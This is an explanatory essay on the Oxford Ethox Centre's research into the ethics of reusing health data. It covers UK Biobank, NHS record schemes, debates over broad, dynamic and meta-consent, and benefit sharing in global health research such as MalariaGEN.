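# The Ethox Centre's work on the ethics of health data sharing and big data research

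## The Ethox Centre and the reuse of health data

The Ethox Centre is a bioethics research centre in Oxford Population Health, a department of the University of Oxford. Its staff study ethical problems in health care and medical research, teach ethics to medical students and scientists, and advise professionals on hard cases. Since the 2000s, part of their work has dealt with health data, the records that hospitals, family doctors and research projects hold about people. Most of the difficult questions concern reuse, or secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. For example, a doctor records a diagnosis to treat a patient, and ten years later a team the patient has never heard of may want that record to study a different disease. Somebody then has to decide whether the team may have it, on what conditions, and who should gain if the study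 leads to a product.

### Origins, method and money

In *The Ethox Centre*, Parker (2009) traces the centre's origins to a project that piloted ethics teaching for Oxford's medical students between 1990 and 1994 and led to the university's first substantive post in medical ethics in 1997. The centre dates from 1998, and Tony Hope was its first director. Michael Parker joined early in 1999 and became director in January 2004. By 2009 the centre had about twenty researchers, administrators and doctoral students.

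The centre's researchers combine interviews and fieldwork with philosophical argument. They use both because an interview study can establish what patients think about data sharing but not whether they are right, and an argument about what patients owe to research can rest on a mistaken belief about what patients were told. Parker did not claim that the centre had a formula for combining the two, and called the question a productive source of debate among his colleagues. In 2009 he and Lindsey Brown were finishing a study, with Mary Dixon-Woods of Leicester University, of how patients, health professionals and researchers viewed the use of medical records for research. Another group at the centre was working on the governance of genetic databases, meaning the rules, committees and procedures that determine who may use data, for what and on what conditions.

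Ethox leads the ethics programme of MalariaGEN, a partnership of researchers in more than twenty countries who study the genetics of resistance to malaria. Parker, Susan Bull and Jantina de Vries ran site visits and training workshops in Mali, Kenya, Vietnam, Thailand and Ghana. They also led the drafting of the network's consent template and its policy on releasing data.

Most of the Ethox Centre's funding has been for individual projects. The Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, funded MalariaGEN, and a separate charity, the Ethox Foundation, has supported the centre since 1998. Wellcome has been the most consistent funder. The centre's *Site map* lists a Wellcome award to lead a "Discovery Research Platform", a grant from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, and a fellowship on the responsible governance of artificial intelligence (AI).

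### The people and their present work

Five people appear repeatedly in the centre's writing on data. Parker is still director and Professor of Bioethics, and according to his University of Oxford profile he also chairs the ethics advisory committee of Genomics England, the company behind the country's large genome-sequencing programme. Mark Sheehan, Professor of Bioethics according to the Ethox Centre's staff list, is a philosopher who works on consent and the governance of research across whole populations. Susan Bull wrote *Best Practices for Ethical Sharing of Individual-Level Health Research Data* (Bull, Cheah and colleagues, 2015) with Parker and others. The paper drew on interviews in five countries. Bull is no longer on the Ethox staff list, and according to her University of Oxford profile she is now Associate Professor in Bioethics at the Pandemic Sciences Institute, where she directs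 a programme on the ethics of epidemics. Mackenzie Graham, Senior Research Fellow in Imaging and Data Ethics, came to Oxford in 2018 and, according to his Ethox Centre profile, studies what would justify public trust in the use of medical images for research. Angeliki Kerasidou, Associate Professor in Bioethics, studies how AI affects trust in medicine and, according to her Ethox Centre profile, once managed the ethics side of MalariaGEN's data access committee.

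The Ethox Centre now does much of its data work under the name of AI. Its *AI Ethics and Health* describes research on the use of electronic health records, biobanks (stores of samples and linked data), genomes and epidemiological data, and on the ethics of an "AI Scientist". *From Human to Machine*, from the British government's research funding agency, UKRI, describes a project by Ethox researcher Aurelia Sauerbrei on what changes when AI systems rather than people collect research data.

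### Inside the Big Data Institute

Ethicists often first see a scientific project when it reaches an ethics committee, with its design already fixed, and Oxford tried to involve them earlier. Much of Ethox works in the same building as the Big Data Institute, a computational research centre where about 350 researchers look for the causes of disease in large data sets. Gil McVean, a statistician and geneticist, explained the arrangement in a talk he gave as the institute's director, which the University of Oxford released as a podcast. He said that he and his colleagues decided at the start to put work on consent, privacy, governance and sharing inside the building, because scientists who consider these issues only later are "starting on the wrong foot".

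In 2017 Ethox joined Oxford's groups in neuroscience ethics, practical ethics and the history of medicine to form the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities. The centre, which has since become Oxford Ethics and Humanities, is in the same building. Its remit covers neuroscience, big data, genomics and global connectedness, according to its *About Us* page.

Teaching is one practical result of this work. Kerasidou co-leads the ethics modules for doctoral students in health data science, so that the people who will write the algorithms study ethics alongside statistics. Working scientists can also bring their dilemmas to open meetings. At the Big Data Institute's *Big Data Ethics Forum* (2019), Catrin Moore, who was estimating the global burden of drug-resistant infection, asked who owns research data and whether it is ethical to store data without sharing it.

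Ethox is also linked to the hospitals through the Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, which moves laboratory findings into patient care. The listed contacts for the centre's ethics group, Sheehan, Graham and Sapfo Lignou, are all from Ethox. They advise researchers on particular studies and work with the national Health Research Authority on how ethics review should run. Access to data and trustworthy governance are two of the four subjects the group names in NIHR Biomedical Research Centre: Oxford's *Ethics in the NIHR BRC*.

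Ethicists who share a building, students and sometimes grants with data scientists may come to see the scientists' problems more readily than the patients'. But they also see how data actually move, which outsiders rarely do.

### Why nobody can list the later uses

UK Biobank shows why reuse has become normal. The project recruited its target of 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, according to bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* (2026). It holds their genetic, lifestyle and health information, which approved researchers anywhere in the world can apply to use.

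In his talk, McVean explains the scientific logic of collecting data before choosing a question. Traditionally, a researcher began with a hypothesis, designed an experiment to test it, and told the participants what the data were for. Each data set answered essentially one question. Geneticists who worked this way chose a gene and a disease that interested them, studied too few people, and published many results that others could not replicate. When it became possible to measure the whole genome in tens of thousands of people, they found it more productive to collect the data first and then see which genes stood out. Biobanks extend this approach beyond the genome, with scientists gathering whatever data they can about people and choosing their questions later.

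Reusing data saves a lot, since one round of recruitment can serve thousands of studies. But staff enrolling a volunteer in 2007 could not describe a study that someone would think of in 2020, perhaps using a new method. UK Biobank therefore asked for broad consent, a single agreement to a range of future studies. McVean himself wondered what being informed could mean for a project "which has no end". He also thought the conditions on researchers were light, since they had to say roughly what they would do and promise not to try to identify anyone.

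The question is more pressing for the medical records in such a collection than for the blood samples, because volunteers gave the samples for research, whereas doctors wrote the records to care for their patients.

### What de-identification does, and how it fails

Researchers who use UK Biobank mostly need individual-level data, meaning records about single persons. A table of averages can't show whether the people with a certain gene variant are the same people who later had strokes. To protect participants, the project's staff de-identify the records by removing direct identifiers before any researcher sees them. The Oversight Committee of UK Biobank (2026) lists these as name, address, email, telephone number and health service number, and adds that some indirect clues are also removed, such as a rare occupation or the free text of clinical notes.

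A health record with the name removed still describes one person in detail. If a row gives a year of birth, a sex, an unusual diagnosis and the dates of three operations, an acquaintance who already knows those facts can work out whose row it is and read everything else in it. Linking another data set to the first adds more facts to match on. It is uncertain how often such identification would succeed in practice. The Oversight Committee complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in the literature on the risk, and proposed new research that would take future AI models into account.

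De-identified data can also leak without anyone re-identifying participants. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data were on sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by the Alibaba Group. Staff found three listings and traced the first to an approved project at a hospital in China, where a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export records. The third had a similar history. Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

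From 2012, approved researchers had downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own computers, under a contract requiring them to delete the files when the project ended. In mid-2024 UK Biobank moved nearly everyone to an online platform with restrictions on downloading participants' records. Researchers could still download their results, however, and no one checked whether those files contained people's records. Committees had approved the projects behind all three listings. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that oversight must continue after a committee grants access and that institutions must answer for what happens to the data afterwards. That seems right, but it cannot fully fix the problems left by the older arrangement. The Oversight Committee could recommend only that UK Biobank remove copies already in researchers' hands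 "as far as possible".

UK Biobank closed the platform, banned the institutions and wrote to every participant so each could decide whether to stay in the study. By November it was planning to reopen in stages, with closer vetting of researchers and their institutions, Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

### Two plans for family doctors' records

UK Biobank holds data on volunteers, whereas the National Health Service (NHS) holds records on almost everyone. The richest NHS records are those of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who see patients over many years. England has twice tried to pool GP records into a full national data set for research, first through care.data, which began in 2013, and then through Data for Planning and Research in 2021. Concerns from patients and privacy groups stopped both schemes, according to *Goldacre review of patient data use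 for research*, a summary of a government-commissioned review led by the Oxford doctor and data scientist Ben Goldacre. To address these concerns, Goldacre proposed a trusted research environment, a secure computing system in which approved researchers can analyse data but cannot take it away.

Legal control of GP records has not changed since then. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a doctor training in general practice, explains that each practice remains the "data controller" for its own patients and decides what to share. However, Ali warns of a proposal to shift control from clinicians to politicians. Patients in England can also choose whether the NHS shares their confidential information for research and planning, with some exceptions.

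The government set up the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) in 2025 to give researchers access to health data from across the United Kingdom. The service is still being built. HDRS announced in *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (6 December 2026) that it would put £7.2 million into eleven projects that link separate sources of NHS data. One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider health records to find out who is most at risk of heart disease and what most affects survival. This is a clear case of secondary use, since hospitals made the scans to treat patients. Researchers will need approval and will work in secure environments.

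The campaign group medConfidential is unpersuaded. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it points out that the service has funding for only five years and complains that researchers are working around patients' choices about their records.

### The Nuffield Council's report of 2015

Between the two failed schemes, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, published a report on data in health care and research. Parker sat on the working party that wrote it. The working party considered care.data and UK Biobank among its examples, and found that neither of the two usual ways of protecting people, asking for their consent or de-identifying their data, was sufficient. Preventing re-identification becomes harder as data sets are linked and reused. Consent does not protect people from the consequences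 of later misuse or cover all of their interests.

The working party wanted the public to take part in governing the use of data. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public participation should be at the heart of big data projects*, it recommended that every data project state publicly who would have access to the data and for what purpose, and then keep reporting on what actually happened. It also recommended that people be told about security breaches, and that deliberate misuse carry penalties up to imprisonment, whether or not anyone was harmed.

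When the report came out, Parker stated the underlying claim: "Compliance with the law is not enough". He thought people should have a say in who uses their data, how and for what purposes, and that no single arrangement would suit every project. Even if consent is not enough, it may still be necessary, and someone then has to explain what a person agrees to when the later studies are unknown. The report's appeal to people's "reasonable expectations" also raises a question of fairness, because those who supply data may reasonably expect something back. Its aim of maintaining public trust assumes that trust is the right thing to ask of patients whose records a distant institution holds.

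## Broad consent and who has authority over later uses

Suppose a woman gives a blood sample to a research collection today, and in 2036 a team wants it for a study nobody has thought of yet. What the team may do with the sample depends on what she agreed to when she gave it. Most of the debate concerns five kinds of consent.

| Kind of consent | What she agrees to today | What happens in 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
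| Specific | One described study | The team must find her and ask again |
| Broad | A range of future studies, chosen under rules that staff explain to her | A committee decides whether the new study falls within the range, and she hears from the team only if it does not |
| Blanket | Any research at all | The team uses the sample |
| Dynamic | Permissions that she sets in an online account and can change at any time | The team follows her current settings, which may tell it to ask her |
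| Meta-consent | How she wants researchers to ask her, for each type of research | Her earlier choice decides: perhaps no request for a university's study, but a request for a company's |

The term "dynamic consent" has two meanings. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, use it for an online link between researchers and donors, through which donors can still give broad consent if they prefer. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in a paper also titled *Dynamic consent*, reserve it for a stricter model in which researchers ask donors about every new study. Some common objections, such as the worry that constant requests will wear people out, apply mainly to the stricter model.

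### Handing the choice to someone else

The standard objection to broad consent is that consent must be informed, and nobody can inform a donor about a study that does not yet exist, so she has not given informed consent to it. The objection is strongest where a donor would care about something that doesn't occur to her. She may be happy to help cancer research and strongly opposed to research with military uses, without imagining that one project could be both. A description of the actual study would have alerted her to this.

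In *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011), Sheehan argued that broad consent can be informed, and that respect for autonomy, meaning a person's right to run her life by her own values, justifies it. Other defenders of broad consent often reply to critics that the risks are small and the benefits large.

His argument starts from the fact that people regularly let others choose for them. If you ask a friend to order for you in a restaurant, you don't know what will arrive, but your friend does not violate your autonomy by ordering. Someone who hands over a choice needs to know how the other person will choose, which values will guide the choice and what it is for, but she doesn't need to know the specific options. A blood donor can learn all this when she donates, because the collection's purpose and rules already exist even though the studies do not. Her consent can therefore be informed,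 and a biobank that acts on it respects a choice she really made. If the argument works, it doesn't depend on any estimate of risk and benefit, which researchers would otherwise be making on her behalf.

Sheehan, Thompson, Parker and five colleagues later took the argument further in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (2019), which calls the belief that only specific consent is valid the "fallacy of specific consent". Bruns and Winkler point out that if broad consent is never informed enough, a biobank must turn away donors who want to give it. They cite a study of German cancer patients in which most preferred broad consent and specific consent was the least accepted model. Making patients who prefer broad consent answer a separate request for every study would be a poor way to respect their autonomy.

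There is also good reason to think that donors most need to know the rules of a collection. In a drug trial the danger comes from the drug, so a description of the trial tells volunteers what they are risking. For people whose blood is stored in a biobank, the main danger is that information about them gets out. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, argue that this danger depends more on how well the biobank is run than on any particular study. The UK Biobank listings of 2026 fit their view, since the records got out through weak control of exports. But knowing how a biobank guards its data doesn't tell donors whether their samples will be used in studies they would find offensive. Mikkelsen and colleagues therefore accept broad consent only with strong ethics review and continuing communication.

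### When the delegate changes

Letting a friend order for you at a restaurant is an easier case than giving broad consent to a biobank, because your friend knows your tastes and orders one meal, which you can send back. The members of a biobank's access committee don't know the donor. The membership will change over ten years, and the committee may approve hundreds of studies.

Broad consent can be acceptable even if donors don't know the committee members. People let pension trustees they have never met invest their savings because published rules and legal duties bind the trustees. The rules make such an arrangement acceptable, so consent should last only as long as the rules do. Sheehan's donor is informed because she knows how the committee will decide, by what values and to what end. His argument therefore implies that broad consent can expire if one of these changes substantially, because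 she would no longer have the information that made her consent informed.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, the philosophers who devised meta-consent, press this point against broad consent. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020), they list changes in methods, purposes, types of data and governance as the causes of expiry. On Sheehan's account, these should not all count equally. The donor has handed over the choice among new methods, so a new laboratory technique does not by itself end her consent, but a new purpose or a new body in charge might.

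The distinction matters when a company requests access. If the consent form said that companies could apply, the donor left that decision to the committee too. If the form described only research by universities and hospitals, a committee that admits a company is changing the purpose she agreed to and should ask for her consent again.

Sheehan and colleagues would have the governing body ask for fresh consent in special circumstances, including changes of policy or of the approach to data access. However, the same body decides whether the circumstances are special enough. It therefore has a reason to conclude that the original consent still gives it authority, especially when asking again would be expensive. An independent reviewer, or a list of triggers for fresh consent in the original form, would remove much of this conflict of interest.

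### The authority problem

The 2019 paper concedes a good deal to the other side. Its authors treat meta-consent as a variety of dynamic consent, and they acknowledge that both systems let a participant choose broad consent. They accept too that biobanks could get round many of the practical difficulties, at some cost. What remains, they argue, is a question that defenders of these systems have not answered. A participant plainly has the right to decide whether to join. Why should she also decide the "nature and shape" of her dealings with the research? They call this the authority problem, and they use three comparisons to show that the answer varies with the activity:

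- An air passenger chooses whether to fly. Once the plane has begun to taxi she cannot get off or redirect it, because safety and efficiency require a fixed plan.
- A volunteer who goes abroad with an aid programme chooses whether to join. The organisers decide what the programme does, and they need to know that volunteers won't drop out when it suits them.
- A customer in a sandwich shop chooses the bread and every topping. She is the authority on her own lunch, and the shop depends on pleasing her.

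Sheehan and colleagues think research resembles the aid programme because it has a goal beyond the participant's own satisfaction, it takes expertise, and future patients lose out if participants change their terms halfway through. They conclude that researchers and those who govern research should design the offer, and participants should accept or decline it as it stands.

In the proposed model, researchers and their institution write a protocol that states what the data are for and how they will be stored and used. They also set up a governing body that includes independent scientists, patient representatives and members of the public. Participants give broad consent for this body to decide who gets access and for which studies. They receive news of the research without being asked to make choices in response. The consent form states in advance whether they can withdraw completely or only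 from future uses.

The three comparisons provide weaker support than claimed. An air passenger knows where the plane is going, so she has given something close to specific consent, with a limit on when she can back out. A blood donor doesn't know how her sample will be used. The flight comparison therefore supports fixed terms of withdrawal but not open-ended consent. Even that support is limited, because removing one sample from half a million endangers nobody, although removing thousands could skew the results.

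The aid programme is a better match. But the paper says that a volunteer might properly renegotiate if she were the only foreign woman in a mostly male village. Organisers can have authority over a programme and still have a duty to listen to the people in it. Some wishes about data are also more like sandwich toppings than the paper allows. If one donor wants to keep her sample from companies, software can exclude it from their studies without changing anyone else's terms. Those studies would then have a somewhat smaller and less representative set of samples.

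The argument is weakest where it moves from expertise to authority. An epidemiologist can work out how many withdrawals would ruin a study, but epidemiology doesn't establish whether a company should profit from the blood or whether the donor should have a say in it. Putting patients and the public on the governing body helps, but then part of the body's authority comes from representing people rather than from knowing more than they do. The 2019 paper treats participants' wishes mainly as useful evidence for designing a programme that people will join, which is a small role for those wishes if the body is supposed to decide on participants' behalf.

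Manson (2019), in *The biobank consent debate*, gives the conclusion a firmer defence that doesn't rely on expertise. He imagines that you ask to borrow his camera for a long holiday and add that he won't be able to reach you. You haven't let him design the terms, but you haven't wronged him, because he can refuse. Likewise, a biobank that honestly offers broad consent doesn't wrong anyone by leaving out other options.

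This argument works for volunteers, and Manson limits his case to biobanks. It is harder to apply to medical records, because a patient can't refuse in the same way when she needs treatment and her doctor has to keep a record of it. Ploug and Holm designed meta-consent with such records in mind, so the two sides are partly arguing about different cases.

### The case for dynamic consent

Kaye and several of her co-authors worked in the same Oxford department as Ethox when they published their paper. Their system grew out of the EnCoRe project, which ran from 2008 to 2012 and developed the idea with three Oxford biobanks. Participants use a website or phone to set their permissions, see what researchers are doing with their samples and say how often they want to hear about it. Software attaches the permissions to the data in encrypted form, so that a later user at another institution knows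 what the donor allowed.

Kaye and colleagues argue that broad consent, given once on paper, cannot keep up with research that goes on for decades and keeps raising new questions. They think respecting people means giving them as much control over their information as is reasonably achievable. A more practical argument is that, under broad consent, a donor who objects to one study usually has to accept it or withdraw altogether. If she could refuse only that study, she might stay, and the biobank would keep her sample for other research. Sheehan and colleagues worry that changing preferences will damage research, but an all-or-nothing rule could also damage it.

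Five years before the 2019 paper raised the authority problem, Kaye and colleagues had also written that the biobank or researcher can set which options participants see, so participants were never meant to have complete control. The 2019 paper notes such limits and points out that nobody had justified where they fall. That objection is fair, but the disagreement is smaller than the paper claims. It allows researchers under broad consent to add any system of updates or renewed consent that serves the research, so a biobank could follow either paper and end up with much the same website.

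The evidence that participants want to use such a website is mixed. *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) reviews the first twelve years of dynamic consent. In focus groups from three biobanks, people liked the idea of reviewing their decisions but could not necessarily imagine changing them, and many barely remembered the original consent. In RUDY, a British study of rare diseases that has used dynamic consent since 2014, most participants had never updated their choices. Teare and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean satisfaction or indifference, and that control may appeal more as an idea than in practice. The low rate of updating does weaken the fear that participants will keep changing the data set while researchers are using it. New platforms are still appearing, and *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*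 (2024) describes one for Australia's ATHENA programme.

### Letting people choose how to be asked

Because people differ in what they care about and whom they trust, Ploug and Holm (2015) propose in *Meta consent* that each citizen fill in a simple online table on coming of age. For every type of data and research, citizens choose specific consent, broad consent, blanket consent or blanket refusal, and they can revise their choices at any time. If a study falls under several headings, the citizen's strictest choice applies. Health authorities decide beforehand whether some research needs no consent at all, so here too an institution sets limits on people's choices.

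Ploug and Holm (2017) then tested the idea in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*. They invited a representative sample of 1,000 Danish adults to use a phone app, and 221 completed it. For private commercial research, 62% wanted researchers to ask them about each study, compared with 30% for public research. Hardly anyone refused outright, and 89% thought it important that citizens have such choices.

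These figures are a problem for any committee that treats a company like any other applicant. They are weaker evidence of how carefully people would choose. The respondents were somewhat better educated than Danes in general and probably more comfortable with technology. Half of them spent 30 seconds or less on the page where they set terms for five types of research. Ploug and Holm measured whether people felt they understood the choices, and recommended that later tests check whether people actually understood them.

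Manson's main practical objection is cost. If 30,000 participants in a biobank choose specific consent, each of their samples can be used in a new study only if the participant takes the time to click. Even if most people choose broad consent, the biobank needs a system that can ask everyone, because anyone might switch. He admits that he has no precise costings. Ploug and Holm (2019) replied that his treatment of costs is incomplete, and in 2020 they argued that a single national platform would avoid the objection. That is plausible for Denmark, where citizens already have identification numbers and official electronic mailboxes. A biobank in a country without them would have to build much more.

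Another difficulty, Mikkelsen and colleagues observe, is that research rarely divides neatly into public and private or national and international. A university study partly funded by a company would count as commercial under the strictest-choice rule, so many academic projects might need to ask a large share of donors individually.

Bruns and Winkler raise a different objection, that meta-consent should not offer broad consent if broad consent is defective. Ploug and Holm can partly answer this, because they wrote in 2017 that broad consent can be informed, since general information is enough for many people. Their remaining objection to broad consent is that it expires, and regular reminders to revisit one's choices would help with that. But a biobank could send the same reminders under ordinary broad consent.

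### Telling donors without asking them

Bruns and Winkler distinguish telling a donor about each study that uses her sample from asking her permission for each one, which the debate had tended to conflate. She may want the information, but it doesn't follow that researchers must get her permission every time. A biobank could take broad consent, tell her about every study through an online account, and let her withdraw if she objects. This would address much of the complaint about missing information with far less effort, provided that she hears about each study before it starts. If she hears only afterwards, withdrawing can prevent later uses of her sample but not the one she objects to.

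*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to automate telling donors how their samples are used. Julian Savulescu co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 paper on authority. Under "demonstrated consent", a donor first consents to certain fields of research. The biobank then links her sample to a unique digital token on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold and check. The blockchain records each planned or completed use, with details such as the study's hypothesis and risks. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, uses these records to answer her questions in ordinary language. She can look as often or as rarely as she likes, and she can change or revoke her consent.

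This would suit a curious donor much better than a yearly newsletter. But the record is only as accurate as what researchers enter in it, and a fluent explanation could still mislead her about a risk. Barnes and colleagues propose a design but don't report a trial of it. If donors behave like RUDY's participants, most will rarely look at the record, so the committee will still have to protect them.

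In *Medical research with human samples and health data*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) recommend discussing an opt-out for data at the scale of a whole health system. Researchers could then use data for certain purposes unless a person refuses. This would move further from specific consent, and it is modelled on the European Health Data Space, a scheme for sharing health records that the European Union was then still planning. An opt-out avoids having to ask each person, but silence is weak evidence of agreement when many people may not know there is anything to refuse. It therefore needs a different justification from Sheehan's, because people have not delegated anything to a committee they have never heard of.

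Recent interviews suggest that patients care a good deal about the conditions under which their data are reused. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations, many of them concerned with rare diseases. The interviewees generally supported the reuse of data, often as a way to give something back. They were less happy with broad consent, because it gave them too little information, named no concrete aim and lasted too long. The sample is small and unusually well informed, and the researchers expected the members to be more favourable to broad consent because their organisations run their own patient registries. One interviewee thought that people who hand over their data permanently should get something in return, at least the ability to see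 which research projects use the data, but did not mean a payment for each data set.

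## Fairness and benefit when data are shared

People can mean different things when they call data sharing fair or unfair. Suppose a research unit on the Kenyan coast spends five years recording illness in nearby villages, then gives the records to a university abroad. The villagers have a claim to protection from harmful uses of the records. They may also claim something in return, such as better treatment for those illnesses. The unit's researchers want recognition and a chance to do the analysis themselves, and they will complain if the foreign university publishes the findings and wins the next grant. Removing every name from the records would help protect the villagers, but it would not improve their treatment or help the researchers publish.

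Benefit sharing means giving those who supplied or produced data a fair share of the resulting benefits. In health research, these are more often better care, training or shared authorship than money.

People's views of the exchange affect what they will let researchers do. A social licence is the permission that the public and participants believe they have given, as distinct from legal permission. England's care.data scheme had legal authority but no social licence. Bull and colleagues contrast a social licence with the mandate that researchers, funders and journals claim when they call for more sharing in the public interest. They expect problems with sharing wherever the claimed mandate goes well beyond the social licence.

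### Releasing malaria genomes

The Ethox researchers had to deal with all three claims when they helped write a data policy for MalariaGEN, the malaria genetics network. Genome scientists and funders had agreed at a 2003 meeting in Fort Lauderdale that researchers should release genomic data immediately. *Knowing who to trust* (2014) records that funders also made public release a condition of MalariaGEN's money. *Ethical Data Release in Genome-Wide Association Studies in Developing Countries* (Parker, Bull and colleagues, 2009) explains why the network nevertheless decided against putting everything online.

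A genome-wide association study compares the genomes of people with and without a disease to find variants that are more common in one group. In Africa, particular variants are often more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Researchers who don't know each person's ethnic group can therefore mistake a variant that is linked to ethnicity for one that protects against malaria, so the data are of little use without ethnic labels. Replacing the names of the ethnic groups with numbers would not hide them, because a fairly simple calculation would show which group each number stands for.

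MalariaGEN chose managed access instead. Applicants sign a legally binding agreement, and an independent committee, initially of six people, decides on each request. Many samples were collected before anyone planned to share data on this scale, so the committee asks local ethics committees what kinds of research the original consent can cover. A local committee might accept medical studies, for example, but not anthropological ones.

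To protect local researchers, the MalariaGEN network allowed them to delay releasing their data set for up to nine months after they received it. Alternatively, they could release it at once and announce which topics they were working on, and applicants would hold back papers on those topics until MalariaGEN had published. The network also trained "data fellows" at its partner sites, because a delay is of little use to a team with nobody to analyse the data. De Vries, Bull and colleagues later explained in *Ethical issues in human genomics research in developing countries* (2011) that open release assumes researchers everywhere have comparable means of analysing data, which many in poor countries lack.

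The policy offered the communities much less. The network hoped its research would contribute to a malaria vaccine, which would be a very large but distant benefit. For the meantime, Parker and colleagues wrote only that the network needed to find good ways to report its findings to the communities and discuss them there.

### Asking people in five countries

Hardly any research outside genetics had asked people in poorer countries what they thought about sharing health data. For *Views of Ethical Best Practices in Sharing Individual-Level Data*, Bull, Roberts and Parker (2015) screened 6,430 abstracts and kept 69 articles. Only five reported empirical studies. These studies were all about researchers and reviewers from mainly rich countries, and none had asked research participants. The review covered only journal articles, and a single reader screened most of the abstracts.

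The five studies show how far researchers' behaviour can fall short of their stated views. In a survey of 317 clinical trial authors, 74% supported sharing de-identified data through repositories. But when another team asked ten authors for data from papers in two journals that required sharing, only one sent any.

To fill the gap, Bull and Parker led an 18-month project in five countries. *Sharing Public Health Research Data* (Parker and Bull 2015) describes the project. Local teams interviewed people who had some experience of research data and ran focus groups for people with less experience, who discussed vignettes (short invented cases). The teams spoke to 231 people between January and October 2014.

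| Country | People | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 66 | Staff of a Mumbai charity working in informal settlements, women who live there, outside researchers and ethics committee members |
| Kenya | 60 | Researchers, health workers, field staff, assistant chiefs and community representatives in Kilifi |
| South Africa | 32 | Researchers, managers and community staff at three research organisations |
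| Thailand | 25 | Research staff and community representatives in Bangkok and on the border with Myanmar |
| Vietnam | 48 | Researchers, officials, ethics committee members, and patients in studies with their relatives |

*Involving Research Stakeholders in Developing Policy on Sharing Public Health Research Data* (Jao, Kombe and colleagues, 2015) includes the Kenyan vignette. In it, a researcher at another government institute in Kenya wants hospital records and details of household water supply, to find out whether good water keeps people out of hospital with diarrhoea. After the group had discussed this, the facilitator changed the details so that the researcher came from outside Africa or was studying a disease that is rare in Kenya. Community members were warier of more distant applicants, because they expected less local benefit and had less reason to trust a stranger.

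Bull and colleagues found that people at the five sites judged sharing by its scientific and medical value, the risk of harm, fairness and reciprocity, and whether they could trust those involved. Almost everyone supported sharing in principle, but researchers at every site strongly preferred to share with collaborators, who would understand how the data had been collected and could be expected to give credit.

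People disagreed most about how much to tell participants. They generally agreed that participants should know their data might be shared and be able to refuse. Some wanted to say little more than that, while others wanted to describe the likely users and purposes in detail. Most accepted broad consent if a body they trusted would oversee later uses. Asking participants for consent again can do harm, since a call to a shared telephone or a visit from field staff may reveal that someone took part in a study.

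Bull and colleagues warn that the results may not hold elsewhere, and some of the samples were narrow. In Thailand the local ethics committee made the team exclude research participants, and the community representatives in the focus group had worked for the research unit. Many people in all five countries had barely heard of data sharing before the discussion, and the facilitators who explained it often came from the programmes that wanted to share data. Support tended to grow as they explained it, perhaps because people understood the idea better or perhaps because they were being polite. Either way, the views people expressed after a discussion of up to four hours are weak evidence of a social licence from others in their communities who have never heard of data sharing.

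### Harm to people nobody has identified

De-identification protects individuals from being identified in the data, but it does much less to prevent harm to a whole group. Hate, Meherally and colleagues (2015) report a worry in Mumbai, in *Sweat, Skepticism, and Uncharted Territory*, that people who wanted to clear an informal settlement might use health data to count its residents and speed up their resettlement. Families would lose their homes even if the data didn't name them. Others might use fertility figures to criticise the residents in the press.

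A Kenyan field worker described something similar in a companion paper, *Research Stakeholders’ Views on Benefits and Challenges for Public Health Research Data* (Jao, Kombe and colleagues, 2015). After a cholera outbreak, the field worker heard health technicians say that people from the affected place were not clean, and people from there felt ashamed.

An access committee can guard against some of this by asking applicants what they want the data for. A list of sensitive data would not be enough, because the danger depends mostly on the use. The water supply records in the Kenyan vignette, for example, could help to prevent diarrhoea but could also support a story about dirty villages. The committee also cannot easily stop a user from changing the purpose later. A Kenyan community representative who opposed data sharing throughout compared it to giving away a shirt, which the new owner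 can leave dirty or pass on.

### What communities want back

Community members in several countries wanted secondary research to address their own health problems, though they did not agree that it must benefit them directly. Some field workers in Mumbai suggested that applicants should provide subsidised services or medicines in return for access. One asked what use the data were if researchers were "just going to write about it". Some of the women from the settlements thought that publicity for their problems could be worthwhile even if nothing else followed.

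The usual argument for sharing data is that it spares participants unnecessary duplicate studies. One of the Kenyan field workers saw a drawback in this. People in Kilifi who join a study often receive medical care through it, so if researchers elsewhere use old data instead, the people they would have recruited lose that care. Repeating studies just to provide care would be wasteful, but the usual argument for efficiency leaves out that the funder saves money while patients with few alternatives lose care. The funder could put some of the money it saves into local clinics.

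In *Trust, Respect, and Reciprocity*, Merson, Phong and colleagues (2015) found that Vietnamese patients and their relatives asked for little and were content to leave decisions to the research doctors. They did not mind companies making a profit, and one woman thought that demanding benefits from drug companies would only push up prices. Merson and colleagues suggest that this trust may reflect the high standing of doctors in Vietnam. If so, it is a poor reason to offer patients less, because people who expect nothing from researchers may still have a fair claim to something in return.

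### When a richer team publishes first

A Kenyan researcher told Jao and colleagues that, under open access, she feared releasing data she did not yet have the skills to analyse, because "someone in Harvard" could walk to a neighbour's office, get the analysis done overnight and publish it. In *Developing Ethical Practices for Public Health Research Data Sharing in South Africa* (Denny, Silaigwana and colleagues, 2015), a South African manager compared data sharing to colonial trade. In the manager's view, the raw material leaves the country, others add the value abroad, and South Africa is poorer for it.

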